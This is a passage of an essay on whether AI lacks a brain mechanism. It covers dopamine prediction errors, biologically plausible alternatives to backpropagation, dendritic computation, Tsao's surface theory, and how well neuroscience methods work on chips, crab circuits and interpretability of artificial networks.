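Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a second later. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the errors change as follows:

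| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| After training, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys matches errors in predicting reward. The monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light appeared, and received fruit juice for doing so. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. The prediction error had moved to the light because the light was now the first sign that juice was coming. If the juice failed to come, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the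 light.

The equation also explains blocking, a puzzle from experiments on rats. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound later added to the light. The light already fully predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested this explanation by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons when the predicted reward arrived. The artificial error signal made the rats learn about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked.

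Schultz had published recordings from these neurons since 1986, so matching them to the equation took about a decade. The field did not accept the match at once. Read Montague recalled in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society account that journals rejected the first paper on the primate data seven times before it appeared in 1996. Later tests were more demanding. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a task with several steps in which the neurons' responses closely followed the rise and fall of the TD error.

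### One error signal or many

In the 1997 account, dopamine neurons all send roughly the same signal, a single number. Work in AI suggested a richer version of this account. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind improved game-playing programs by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. One way to do this is to give different predictors different learning rates for good and bad surprises.

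Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor with learning rate $\alpha^+$ for positive errors and $\alpha^-$ for negative ones stops changing, on average, when

$$\alpha^+(10 - V) = \alpha^-V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = 10\,\frac{\alpha^+}{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-}$$

If the predictor learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction as from rewards below it, the prediction settles at 7.5. If the rates are reversed, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 would therefore be below the first prediction and above the second.

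Dabney, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and their co-authors (2020) looked for this pattern in mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. Each dopamine neuron had a reversal point, an amount above which it fired more than usual and below which it fired less. These points differed substantially between neurons, and some neurons responded positively even to the second-smallest reward. If all the neurons carried the same error, their reversal points should have been about the same. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similar diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex.

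Dopamine neurons also differ in how much they discount future rewards. A neuron with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the same value, 0.5, to one drop of juice after one step and to four drops after three steps, since $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$. A neuron with $\gamma = 0.9$ values them at 0.9 and 2.9. Together, the two neurons can distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, which neither can do reliably alone. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found such a range of discount factors in mice. A neuron's factor in one task correlated with its factor in another, so it seems to be a property of the cell. Paul Masset told Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that researchers had previously taken this variety for noise.

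Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combined the two ideas in a model in which dopamine neurons together learn how large future rewards may be and when they may come. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that time horizons in rats also vary by region, getting shorter from the lower part of the striatum to its upper outer part. A range of horizons could help an animal that has to time the notes of a song in fractions of a second and also hunt for hours.

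### A rival account of dopamine

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues argued in Science in 2022 that dopamine supports a different kind of learning, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back and works out whether some cue came before it more often than chance would explain. Suppose a light comes before every reward, but only one light in ten is followed by a reward. An animal looking forward from the light would expect a reward only 10% of the time, but looking back from a reward, it would find that the light always came first, which makes the light a good candidate for a cause.

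The two theories make different predictions for untrained mice that receive drops of sugar water at random times. A simple TD model predicts that the dopamine response will start high and then stay level or shrink, because the first drop is the most surprising. The causal theory predicts that the response will grow as the mouse learns that drops are worth explaining. Jeong and colleagues found that the response grew. They reported eleven tests in all and concluded that their theory explained the results better.

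Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which mice sometimes received extra rewards without a cue. A TD model could explain the dopamine signals if it properly represented the waiting time between trials, and the causal model did not fit them as well. But biologists have not settled which representation the brain uses. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over time. As long as that is unclear, a TD modeller can choose a representation that suits the data, which makes the theory hard to refute.

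*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) provides the best recent evidence for TD. It traced a loop between dopamine neurons and a group of neurons in the striatum. Dopamine strengthened the striatal neurons' responses to whatever the animal had just sensed, and those neurons in turn changed how much the dopamine neurons fired. When the researchers stimulated the striatal neurons steadily, dopamine activity settled below its normal level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. The TD equation predicts this, because if the prediction $V$ stays constant and no reward comes, the error is $\gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$, which is negative and becomes more negative as $V$ increases. If the circuit responded only to changes in $V$, dopamine activity would have returned to normal.

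About four decades after Sutton and Barto began publishing on the method, there is good evidence that mammals have a circuit able to compute its reward prediction error. Researchers still dispute how much of an animal's learning depends on that error and how the brain keeps track of time. But reward prediction error is a poor candidate for the mechanism that AI lacks, because programs used it before anyone recognised it in a brain.

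### Why backpropagation looks impossible in a brain

A reward error indicates whether things went better or worse than expected, but not which of the brain's trillions of synapses should change. Schultz and colleagues recognized this limit in their own model and warned that an animal guided only by a single number broadcast across its brain might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

Artificial networks get a separate instruction for every connection from backpropagation. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which the inputs $x$ produce hidden activities $h = f(W_1x)$ and outputs $y = W_2h$. If $e_k$ is the amount by which output $k$ falls short of its target, the updates are

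$$\Delta W_{2,ki} = \eta\, e_k h_i$$

$$\Delta W_{1,ij} = \eta \Big(\sum_k e_k W_{2,ki}\Big) f'(a_i)\, x_j$$

where $a_i$ is the total input to hidden neuron $i$. The first update needs only the output neuron's own error and the activity of the neuron that feeds it. The second is harder. A synapse from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$ can sense $x_j$ and how active its own neuron is. The sum in brackets, however, contains errors that arise elsewhere, and each error is multiplied by the strength of a synapse on another cell. Nothing known carries those strengths back along the axon.

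The sum matters because it differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose two outputs are both too low by 0.5. A hidden neuron that connects to them with weights of 2 and −1 gets a signal of $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so it should become more active. Its neighbour, with weights of −1 and 0, gets −0.5 and should become less active. A single number sent to both would be wrong for one of them. Francis Crick made objections of this kind in 1989, three years after backpropagation became popular. Neuroscientists have been looking for ways around them since.

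### Ways around the problem

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn from a feedback signal computed without the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces $W_{2,ki}$ in the bracketed sum with fixed random numbers. As the network trains, its forward weights gradually come to resemble the random feedback weights, which makes the feedback useful. The method worked about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits. But when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried such methods in 2018 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results were much worse.

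Predictive coding can supply the missing instruction locally. In each layer, some neurons represent the layer's current guess and others represent the difference between that guess and what the neighbouring layer predicts. Activity adjusts until the differences are as small as possible, and then each synapse changes according to the activity at its two ends. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that under certain conditions these changes come close to those of backpropagation. The scheme requires neurons that signal errors, feedback connections that match the forward ones, and time for the activity to settle. Each of these is plausible in the cortex, but nobody has found them working together there as the theory requires.

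Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that the settling phase has its own advantage. In what they call prospective configuration, neurons first move towards the activity they should have after learning, and synapses then change to make that activity easier to reach. One of their examples is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it hears nothing but smells the salmon as usual.

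A very small network can show the difference. Let the sight of the river be an input of 1 that activates one hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and let all three weights be 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, backpropagation lowers the input weight and the sound weight to 0.8 each. The expected sound falls to 0.64, as it should, but the expected smell falls to 0.8, although the smell had been predicted correctly. In prospective configuration the hidden activity $h$ first settles where it minimises

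$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^2$$

which is at $h = 2/3$. The smell weight then rises slightly to compensate for the weaker hidden activity. The expected sound becomes 0.85 and the expected smell 0.97. The correction is smaller, but it does only about a third as much damage for each unit of improvement.

Avoiding such damage is one of the abilities that Zador and colleagues say AI lacks, so prospective configuration is a serious candidate for a missing learning rule. Song and colleagues also found that it reproduced results from several human and animal learning experiments, though this match does not show that the cortex works this way. The settling makes the method slow on ordinary computers, which may be one reason developers of large models have not adopted it.

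### Looking for the teaching signal

Experimenters who want to find a neuron-specific teaching signal usually have the problem that they do not know which neurons ought to become more active. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT solved this by deciding for themselves. Their experiment, first reported in 2023, went as follows:

1. Choose two groups of four or five neurons each, mixed together in the same part of a mouse's cortex.
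2. Connect them to a screen through a computer, so that activity in one group turns a striped pattern towards a target and activity in the other turns it away.
3. Reward the mouse when the pattern reaches the target.
4. While the mouse learns, record each neuron's cell body and also its apical dendrite, the long branch that reaches the surface of the cortex and receives much of the feedback from other areas.

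The difference between dendrite and cell body activity carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs in the two groups. If the brain used only a broadcast signal, both groups should have received the same one. The sign also predicted whether a neuron would become more or less active with learning. This pattern is what a neuron-specific teaching signal should look like, and it is the most direct evidence so far that the cortex has one. However, because the experimenters had connected these neurons directly to the outcome, the result does not show how a signal would travel back through several layers of neurons, which is the hard part of the problem.

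Synapses do not all follow the same learning rule. William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues (2025) tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to grow stronger if they were active together with their neighbours. Those on the basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body, grew stronger if they were active when the neuron itself fired. Stopping the neurons from firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones. Most artificial networks, by contrast, apply a single rule everywhere. Nobody has shown what the brain gains from using more than one.

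Neuroscientists are still discovering rules for how synapses change. In the standard account, a synapse strengthens when the two neurons it connects fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually many times. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described a different rule in the mouse hippocampus, in which one long surge of voltage in a neuron's dendrites strengthens synapses active up to several seconds before or after it. With this rule, a neuron can learn to respond to a particular place after a single visit. Neuroscientists had missed this fast learning mechanism for decades in one of the most studied parts of the brain, so it would be surprising if there were no others left to find.

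Progress is slow partly because of limits on what experimenters can measure. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, point out that researchers can read every weight in an artificial network throughout its training, which is still impossible in an animal. Comparing brains and networks only after they have learned is a poor substitute. The best image networks can predict about 60% of the variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, but much weaker networks do only five percentage points worse. For most visual areas, even untrained networks come within five to ten points of trained ones. Such comparisons therefore cannot show whether the cortex learned by backpropagation.

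After more than three decades of work on Crick's objection, it is reasonably clear that synapses follow several learning rules and that some neurons receive individual teaching signals. Nobody knows what computes those signals or what quantity the cortex optimizes. Marblestone suggested to Patel that each area may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model learns to predict only the next token. He also thought the brain might use "crappy versions of backprop" that reach through a few layers. In that case AI would already have the better learning rule, and the brain's advantage would need another source.

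### How much does one neuron compute?

A real neuron, unlike a unit in an artificial neural network, receives its inputs at thousands of points along its branching dendrites. Recordings since the 1990s have shown that dendrites can produce their own spikes.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) measured the complexity of a single neuron by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They gave the model random input at 1,278 synapses and trained the networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. To imitate it well, a network needed seven layers of 128 units each. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so nearby inputs can reinforce one another.

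The number of artificial units needed to imitate a cortical neuron depends heavily on the kind of network used. If every neuron were worth 900 units, comparisons between brains and networks that treat one neuron as one unit would be badly wrong. However, Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the original network had millions. Their model had a few slowly fading memories, so it did not need many layers to keep track of recent input. It used fewer than eight parameters per synapse, which is not very far from the usual practice of counting each synapse as one weight.

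A system that computes something simple can also be hard to imitate. Predicting the exact voltages inside a transistor takes complicated equations, even though the transistor acts only as a switch in a computer. Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network was enough to predict a simulated neuron's average firing rate. Most of the complexity that Beniaguev and colleagues measured may be irrelevant if the rest of the brain uses only this rate, but much of it may be useful if exact spike times carry information.

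Some experiments suggest that brains use the extra complexity of biological neurons. Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues (2020) studied cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and found dendritic spikes that were largest at a certain level of input and shrank when the input was stronger. A dendrite with this property could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a standard artificial unit cannot do. Naoya Takahashi, Larkum and colleagues (2016) showed that suppressing activity in the apical dendrites of mice made the animals worse at noticing faint touches to a whisker. Dendrites therefore affect perception, but neither experiment shows that the brain needs each neuron to work as a deep network.

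For AI, the more important result may be that ordinary artificial units, trained by backpropagation, could reproduce what the simulated cell's dendrites did. Since combining simple units in this way is evidently possible, anyone who thinks AI is held back by its lack of dendrites has to argue that it takes too many resources or that the units are too hard to train. Nobody knows how many of a neuron's possible computations a living brain uses, or whether, as Harnett's experiment suggests, dendrites matter more for learning than for the computation itself.

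### Tsao's theory of surfaces

In *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2021), the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and the engineer Thomas Tsao describe one way a brain could separate objects from their backgrounds, as Garimella and colleagues' chicks did, without any training. They assume only that objects have smooth, textured surfaces under steady light and that the viewer or the objects move.

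The difficulty is that some edges in an image are the borders of objects and others are only markings, such as a sticker on an apple. Tsao and Tsao tell them apart by comparing two views from slightly different positions:

1. Find all the edges in the image.
2. On each side of an edge, check whether the patch in one view can be stretched smoothly, like a sheet of rubber, to fit the patch in the other.
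3. If this works on both sides, the edge is a marking on a continuous surface.
4. If it works on one side only, the edge is a border. On the other side, a strip of background has come into view or disappeared. The side that still fits belongs to the object.

A round object is a harder case, because moving sideways also reveals a little more of the object itself. Tsao and Tsao prove that for a small movement $\varepsilon$, the width of the new strip of background is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the width of the new strip of the object is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the object's strip is roughly a hundred times thinner, so the two are easy to distinguish.

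Keeping track of an object is then fairly simple. Two views show the same object if a chain of overlapping patches links them. For example, the front and back of a horse look nothing alike, but someone walking around it sees a series of overlapping patches that connect the two. Tsao and Tsao tested the method only on high-quality, computer-generated video, and expected it to extend to natural scenes. The proofs show that the light reaching a moving eye contains enough information to separate objects, but not that brains use it in this way.

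Tsao had the idea long before the paper. A grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, predicts a "topological engine" at very early stages of the visual cortex. Later experiments in mice did not find one. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023), which Tsao co-authored, reports an experiment in which animals had to find a figure whose texture moved in the opposite direction to its background. Humans, macaques and mouse lemurs could do this with any texture. Mice largely failed, and with natural textures they memorised the patterns. Neurons in three visual areas of the mouse brain also did not separate figures independently of texture. This counts against Zador's view that human brains use no fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. Neuroscientists may therefore have to look for this mechanism in primates, where experiments are slower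 and more expensive.

In December 2025 the Astera Institute, a research foundation in California, appointed Tsao chief scientist of a new neuroscience division with more than $600 million in funding over ten years. Its starting hypothesis is that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them (Astera, 2025). The researchers intend to find the units by recording from large numbers of neurons, then stimulate neurons in patterns the animal has never produced and see whether the predicted perception follows. This would be a much stronger test than recording alone, because stimulation based on a wrong theory should produce a different perception from the one predicted.

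In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera co-founder McCaleb raised the commitment to over $1 billion and put an AI team alongside Tsao's. His reasons are close to the missing-mechanism claim. He writes that current AI cannot learn continuously as people do or stay coherent over long plans, and that the brain probably uses principles that current designs do not capture. The point about long plans looks weaker now that AI agents complete software projects lasting days, but current AI still cannot learn continuously as people do.

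The programme has not yet reported a test of the surface theory. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* lists the brain's machinery for tracking objects among the things the programme is mapping, but gives no findings. Tsao was still planning the move from Berkeley in early December 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026).

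Yuelin Shi, Tsao and colleagues published a related result in Nature in 2026. They showed three macaques thousands of pictures and recorded from neurons that specialise in faces. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that the neurons first responded to general features that many objects share, such as roundness. About 100 milliseconds later they switched to features that distinguish one face from another, such as the distance between the eyes. They did not switch for pictures of other objects. Units in a standard image network keep the same tuning throughout, and Tsao thinks a code that changes over time could be a new model for AI, though nobody has yet shown that it would help. The group's early evidence suggests that circuits within the neurons' own brain area cause the switch, but the group has not ruled out signals from higher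 areas.

If primates turn out to separate objects as Tsao and Tsao propose, neuroscientists will have taken well over a decade to confirm an algorithm that engineers could already read and program. Meanwhile, AI developers have taught networks to separate objects without waiting for brain research, by training them on very large collections of images. The theory might still let machines learn this from much less data, as chicks do.

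## Testing neuroscience's methods on systems that can be checked

Neuroscientists missed the hippocampus's fast learning rule for decades, and they may have recorded other mechanisms without recognising them. More recordings will help only if analysis methods can identify a mechanism in the data, and those methods are hard to test on the brain because nobody knows the right answer. Some researchers have therefore tried them on engineered systems, where the results can be checked.

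### The radio and the microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time to see when the music stopped. One laboratory would prove that a long metal rod was essential, and another would prove the same of a piece of graphite. These parts are evidently two aerials, and the laboratories would argue until someone found the switch that determines which one the radio needs. The biologists would eventually catalogue every part and connection, and could replace a part that had visibly burned out. But they could not repair a radio that was out of tune, because a badly adjusted component looks the same as a well adjusted one. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could,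 because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language.

Fifteen years later, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried something similar on a real device, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, the Atari game console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. The resulting simulation runs the original games and shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas said of the chip in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level."

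Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. The games ran without a player because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick.

Engineers know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. Some of these parts, called registers, each hold a small number, and an arithmetic unit combines the numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this description the usual methods of neuroscience would recover.

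### What the analyses returned

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. About 1,565 of these lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors in this last group do general jobs, such as forming part of an adder. But a brain part that mattered for only one behaviour would look specialised for it, so a researcher using the same reasoning might conclude that some of these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

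Neuroscientists also plot how a neuron's firing varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five they presented had a direct role in setting brightness. They probably seemed tuned because both their activity and the picture changed between stages of the game.

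Analyses of many transistors together did little better. Among 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, yet a model that treated them as independent predicted their joint activity very poorly. Real neurons show the same combination, and researchers often assume that it reveals how the neurons interact, but in the chip it came from very simple interactions. Average activity in each region of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were only a by-product of the computation.

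Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of a second region's activity, beyond what the second region's own past allows. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

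Jonas and Kording then summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors together as a mixture of six patterns. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These were real features of the chip, but they did not show that it was executing instructions.

The wiring diagram gave the best result. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording sorted the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections and positions. The groups made sense to computer architects. One contained transistors that store information, and two contained mostly inverters, which turn a one into a zero and a zero into a one. This was a partial success, but it did not explain how the chip computes.

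None of these methods searches for a hierarchy of parts within parts, and starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled what code the chip was running. They also thought a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that the study's problem was the lack of a theory of which structures do which jobs, not a lack of data.

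### Is a chip a fair test?

An obvious objection is that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel, and have thousands of inputs each, whereas a transistor has three terminals. A small team designed the chip over a few years, while the brain evolved. Jonas and Kording list most of these differences and advise caution about generalising, but they argue that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one kind of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it, so they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

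This answer is good but not conclusive, because a method can suit a complicated system better than a simple one. Jonas and Kording concede that studying what neurons are tuned to may be more justified in brains, where different areas are more specialised, though they suspect this specialisation is partly an illusion.

The comparison may also understate how hard neuroscience's task is. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules to find. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) goes further, concluding that scientists must give up the assumption that reverse engineering can explain and duplicate complex cognitive systems. Reverse engineering assumes that each function belongs to a part that researchers can study separately, but parts that evolved together may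 not separate this way. Schierwagen's conclusion is too sweeping, since the reflex that steadies the eyes does have identifiable parts with identifiable jobs. Whether there are limits for every possible method is a question for mathematical proofs. Still, some of what the cortex does may not have a tidy mechanism behind it.

Lesions can be very informative when researchers have rival theories to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to plan a movement and wait before making it. Neurons in both halves of a motor area stayed active during the wait. Each half might have been maintaining the plan by itself, or the two might have depended on each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before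 the wait ended. So either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

The work on dopamine similarly went well because neuroscientists could compare their recordings with an existing equation. If neuroscience needs candidate theories this badly, AI research may be one of the better places to get them.

### One rhythm from millions of circuits

Lazebnik's problem with the tunable parts of a radio has a counterpart in one of the best-studied circuits in neuroscience, a small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters. The cluster drives the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order to move part of the stomach. Biologists know which neurons connect to which, so they can ask how precisely the animal has to set the strength of each connection.

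In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, with different electrical properties. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the other three could take six, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron. The number of possible circuits was

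$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 20{,}250{,}000$$

Prinz and her colleagues simulated every circuit, which took several months. In 4,047,375 of them, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The team then compared the timing with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst. The timing of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all those simulated, fell within the normal range on every measure.

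These successful circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Even circuits that matched one another to within 10% on all 15 measures could differ widely in their synapses. The remaining synapse, from the second neuron to the third, was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits. It is also weak in real animals, so the rhythm does reveal a little about the circuit.

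The settings work only in certain combinations, so averaging each one separately across animals can be misleading. Suppose a rhythm required the product of two strengths to be 12. An animal with strengths of 2 and 6 would have the rhythm, as would one with 6 and 2. The average strengths would be 4 and 4, with a product of 16, so a model built from them would not produce the rhythm even though every measurement was correct.

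This evidence comes from a simplified model that leaves out two types of neuron and treats each remaining neuron as a single compartment. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether such databases can show that real circuits vary this much. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer circuits might qualify if they also had to work when neuromodulators changed their neurons' properties. But biologists have measured severalfold differences between animals in the membrane currents of the same identified neuron. In a newer modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, circuits with closely matched rhythms still covered more than 94% of the allowed range for seven of 15 parameters.

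Researchers have partly adapted to the problem. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing circuits can reveal differences that are hidden during normal activity. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method that estimates the whole range of settings that fit the data, instead of a single answer, across 31 parameters of the stomach circuit.

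This has mixed implications for the missing-mechanism claim. Attempts to infer a brain's exact settings from its behaviour will usually fail, because the behaviour does not determine them. But copying the function may not require the exact settings, since hundreds of thousands of combinations will work.

### Artificial networks as a test with complete access

Researchers who study artificial networks can read every weight, repeat an experiment with exactly the same input, and undo any damage they cause. If complete data were enough, they should understand these networks well.

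Researchers have explained some parts of artificial neural networks. In language models, they have found induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They have also traced the components that complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In some small networks trained on arithmetic, they have worked out how the network calculates its answers. Since 2024, they have also applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often say what a feature responds to.

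As of November 2026, researchers could describe many features in large models and explain particular behaviours, but could not fully explain how any large model works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They list incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 50 million times the number of switching transistors in the 6502.

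The errors are also familiar from neuroscience. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can often decode information from a network's activity that the network does not use. Removing a component can also mislead researchers, because later components partly compensate. Similarly, briefly silencing one song area in songbirds disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that area recover. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) add that locating something does not explain it. For example, researchers found layers in a language model that carry facts, but changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts.

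Hu and colleagues cite encouraging work in which models of different sizes and at different stages of training used much the same algorithm, although different components carried it out. The stomach circuit also produces the same rhythm with many different settings. In both cases the algorithm is more stable than the parts, so researchers may do better to look for the algorithm.

Slow progress in understanding artificial networks is strong evidence that finding mechanisms is hard even with perfect data. Jonas and Kording had already suggested that the brain may be just as hard to understand if it learns by anything like gradient descent. But this slow progress is weak evidence that AI has to wait for mechanisms to be found, because engineers built all these networks without understanding what they would learn.

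### Building without a full explanation

Byrnes agrees that fully explaining the brain could take centuries, but he thinks building something like it is far easier, partly because a circuit's function can be much simpler than its mechanism.

Byrnes gives the stomach circuit as an example. Its mechanism is very complicated, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. He argues more generally that if a circuit does something useful, people should be able to work out what it does and why that helps, and then write a program with the same effect. He also quotes Hanson's example of artificial ears, which let deaf people hear without reproducing most of the ear's biology.

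Byrnes expects human intelligence to be easier to understand, in this sense, than everything a microscopic worm's hundred or so neurons do to help it survive. Researchers know which abilities they need to explain in human intelligence, including conversation and invention. But they couldn't easily tell whether a small quirk of a worm's neurons is an accident or saves a worm's life once in several generations. Byrnes agrees that the human brain is far harder to understand in a like-for-like comparison.

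Artificial networks support his distinction between building and explaining. The engineers who trained GPT-3 knew its learning rule, but not what its weights would contain after training. If the brain is similar, neuroscientists could find the learning rule that AI needs while still being unable to explain almost everything in an adult cortex.

Byrnes's argument is weakest at the step from a circuit's function to a program. Anyone can see what the stomach circuit is for by watching the stomach, but nobody knows what quantity learning improves in the cortex, so a programmer doesn't know what to write. Neuroscientists also have to infer the brain's learning rule, whereas engineers chose the one their networks use. Byrnes makes an exception for the innate reactions in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which may be compromises between hundreds of ancestral situations and have no simple description.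 His argument is therefore more convincing for human-level AI than for human-like AI.

### How to recognise the right algorithm

Suppose a neuroscientist proposes a design for part of the visual cortex. The usual test is to show the same pictures to an animal and to a network with that design, and see how well the network's activity predicts the animal's neurons. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, checked this test by replacing the animal with a network whose design they knew:

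1. Choose one of six designs as the stand-in for the brain, and record 3,000 units from each layer while it processes pictures.
2. Train networks with all six designs on the same data. With one exception, the network with the correct design starts from different random weights.
3. Predict each recorded unit's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of a candidate network.
4. Rank the candidates by how closely their predictions match the true responses.

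The correct design usually scored highest, but for several layers a wrong one did. One network had no recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier processing, yet it most closely matched a design that has them. A neuroscientist with that result would have reported a mechanism that did not exist. A second standard measure, which compares overall patterns of activity, ranked the correct design first each time, though sometimes by a small margin.

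Real brains are harder to identify, because their exact design is unlikely to be among the candidate models. When Han and colleagues left the exact design out of the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, the two families' scores overlapped across almost all layers. Natural pictures and more recorded units made identification more reliable. But the test already used 3,000 units per layer, and Han and colleagues estimate that experimenters typically record about 400 neurons across four visual areas combined.

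They also found that AlexNet, an image network from 2012, predicts neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. So a model can predict neurons as well as one with the correct design would, even if its own design is wrong.

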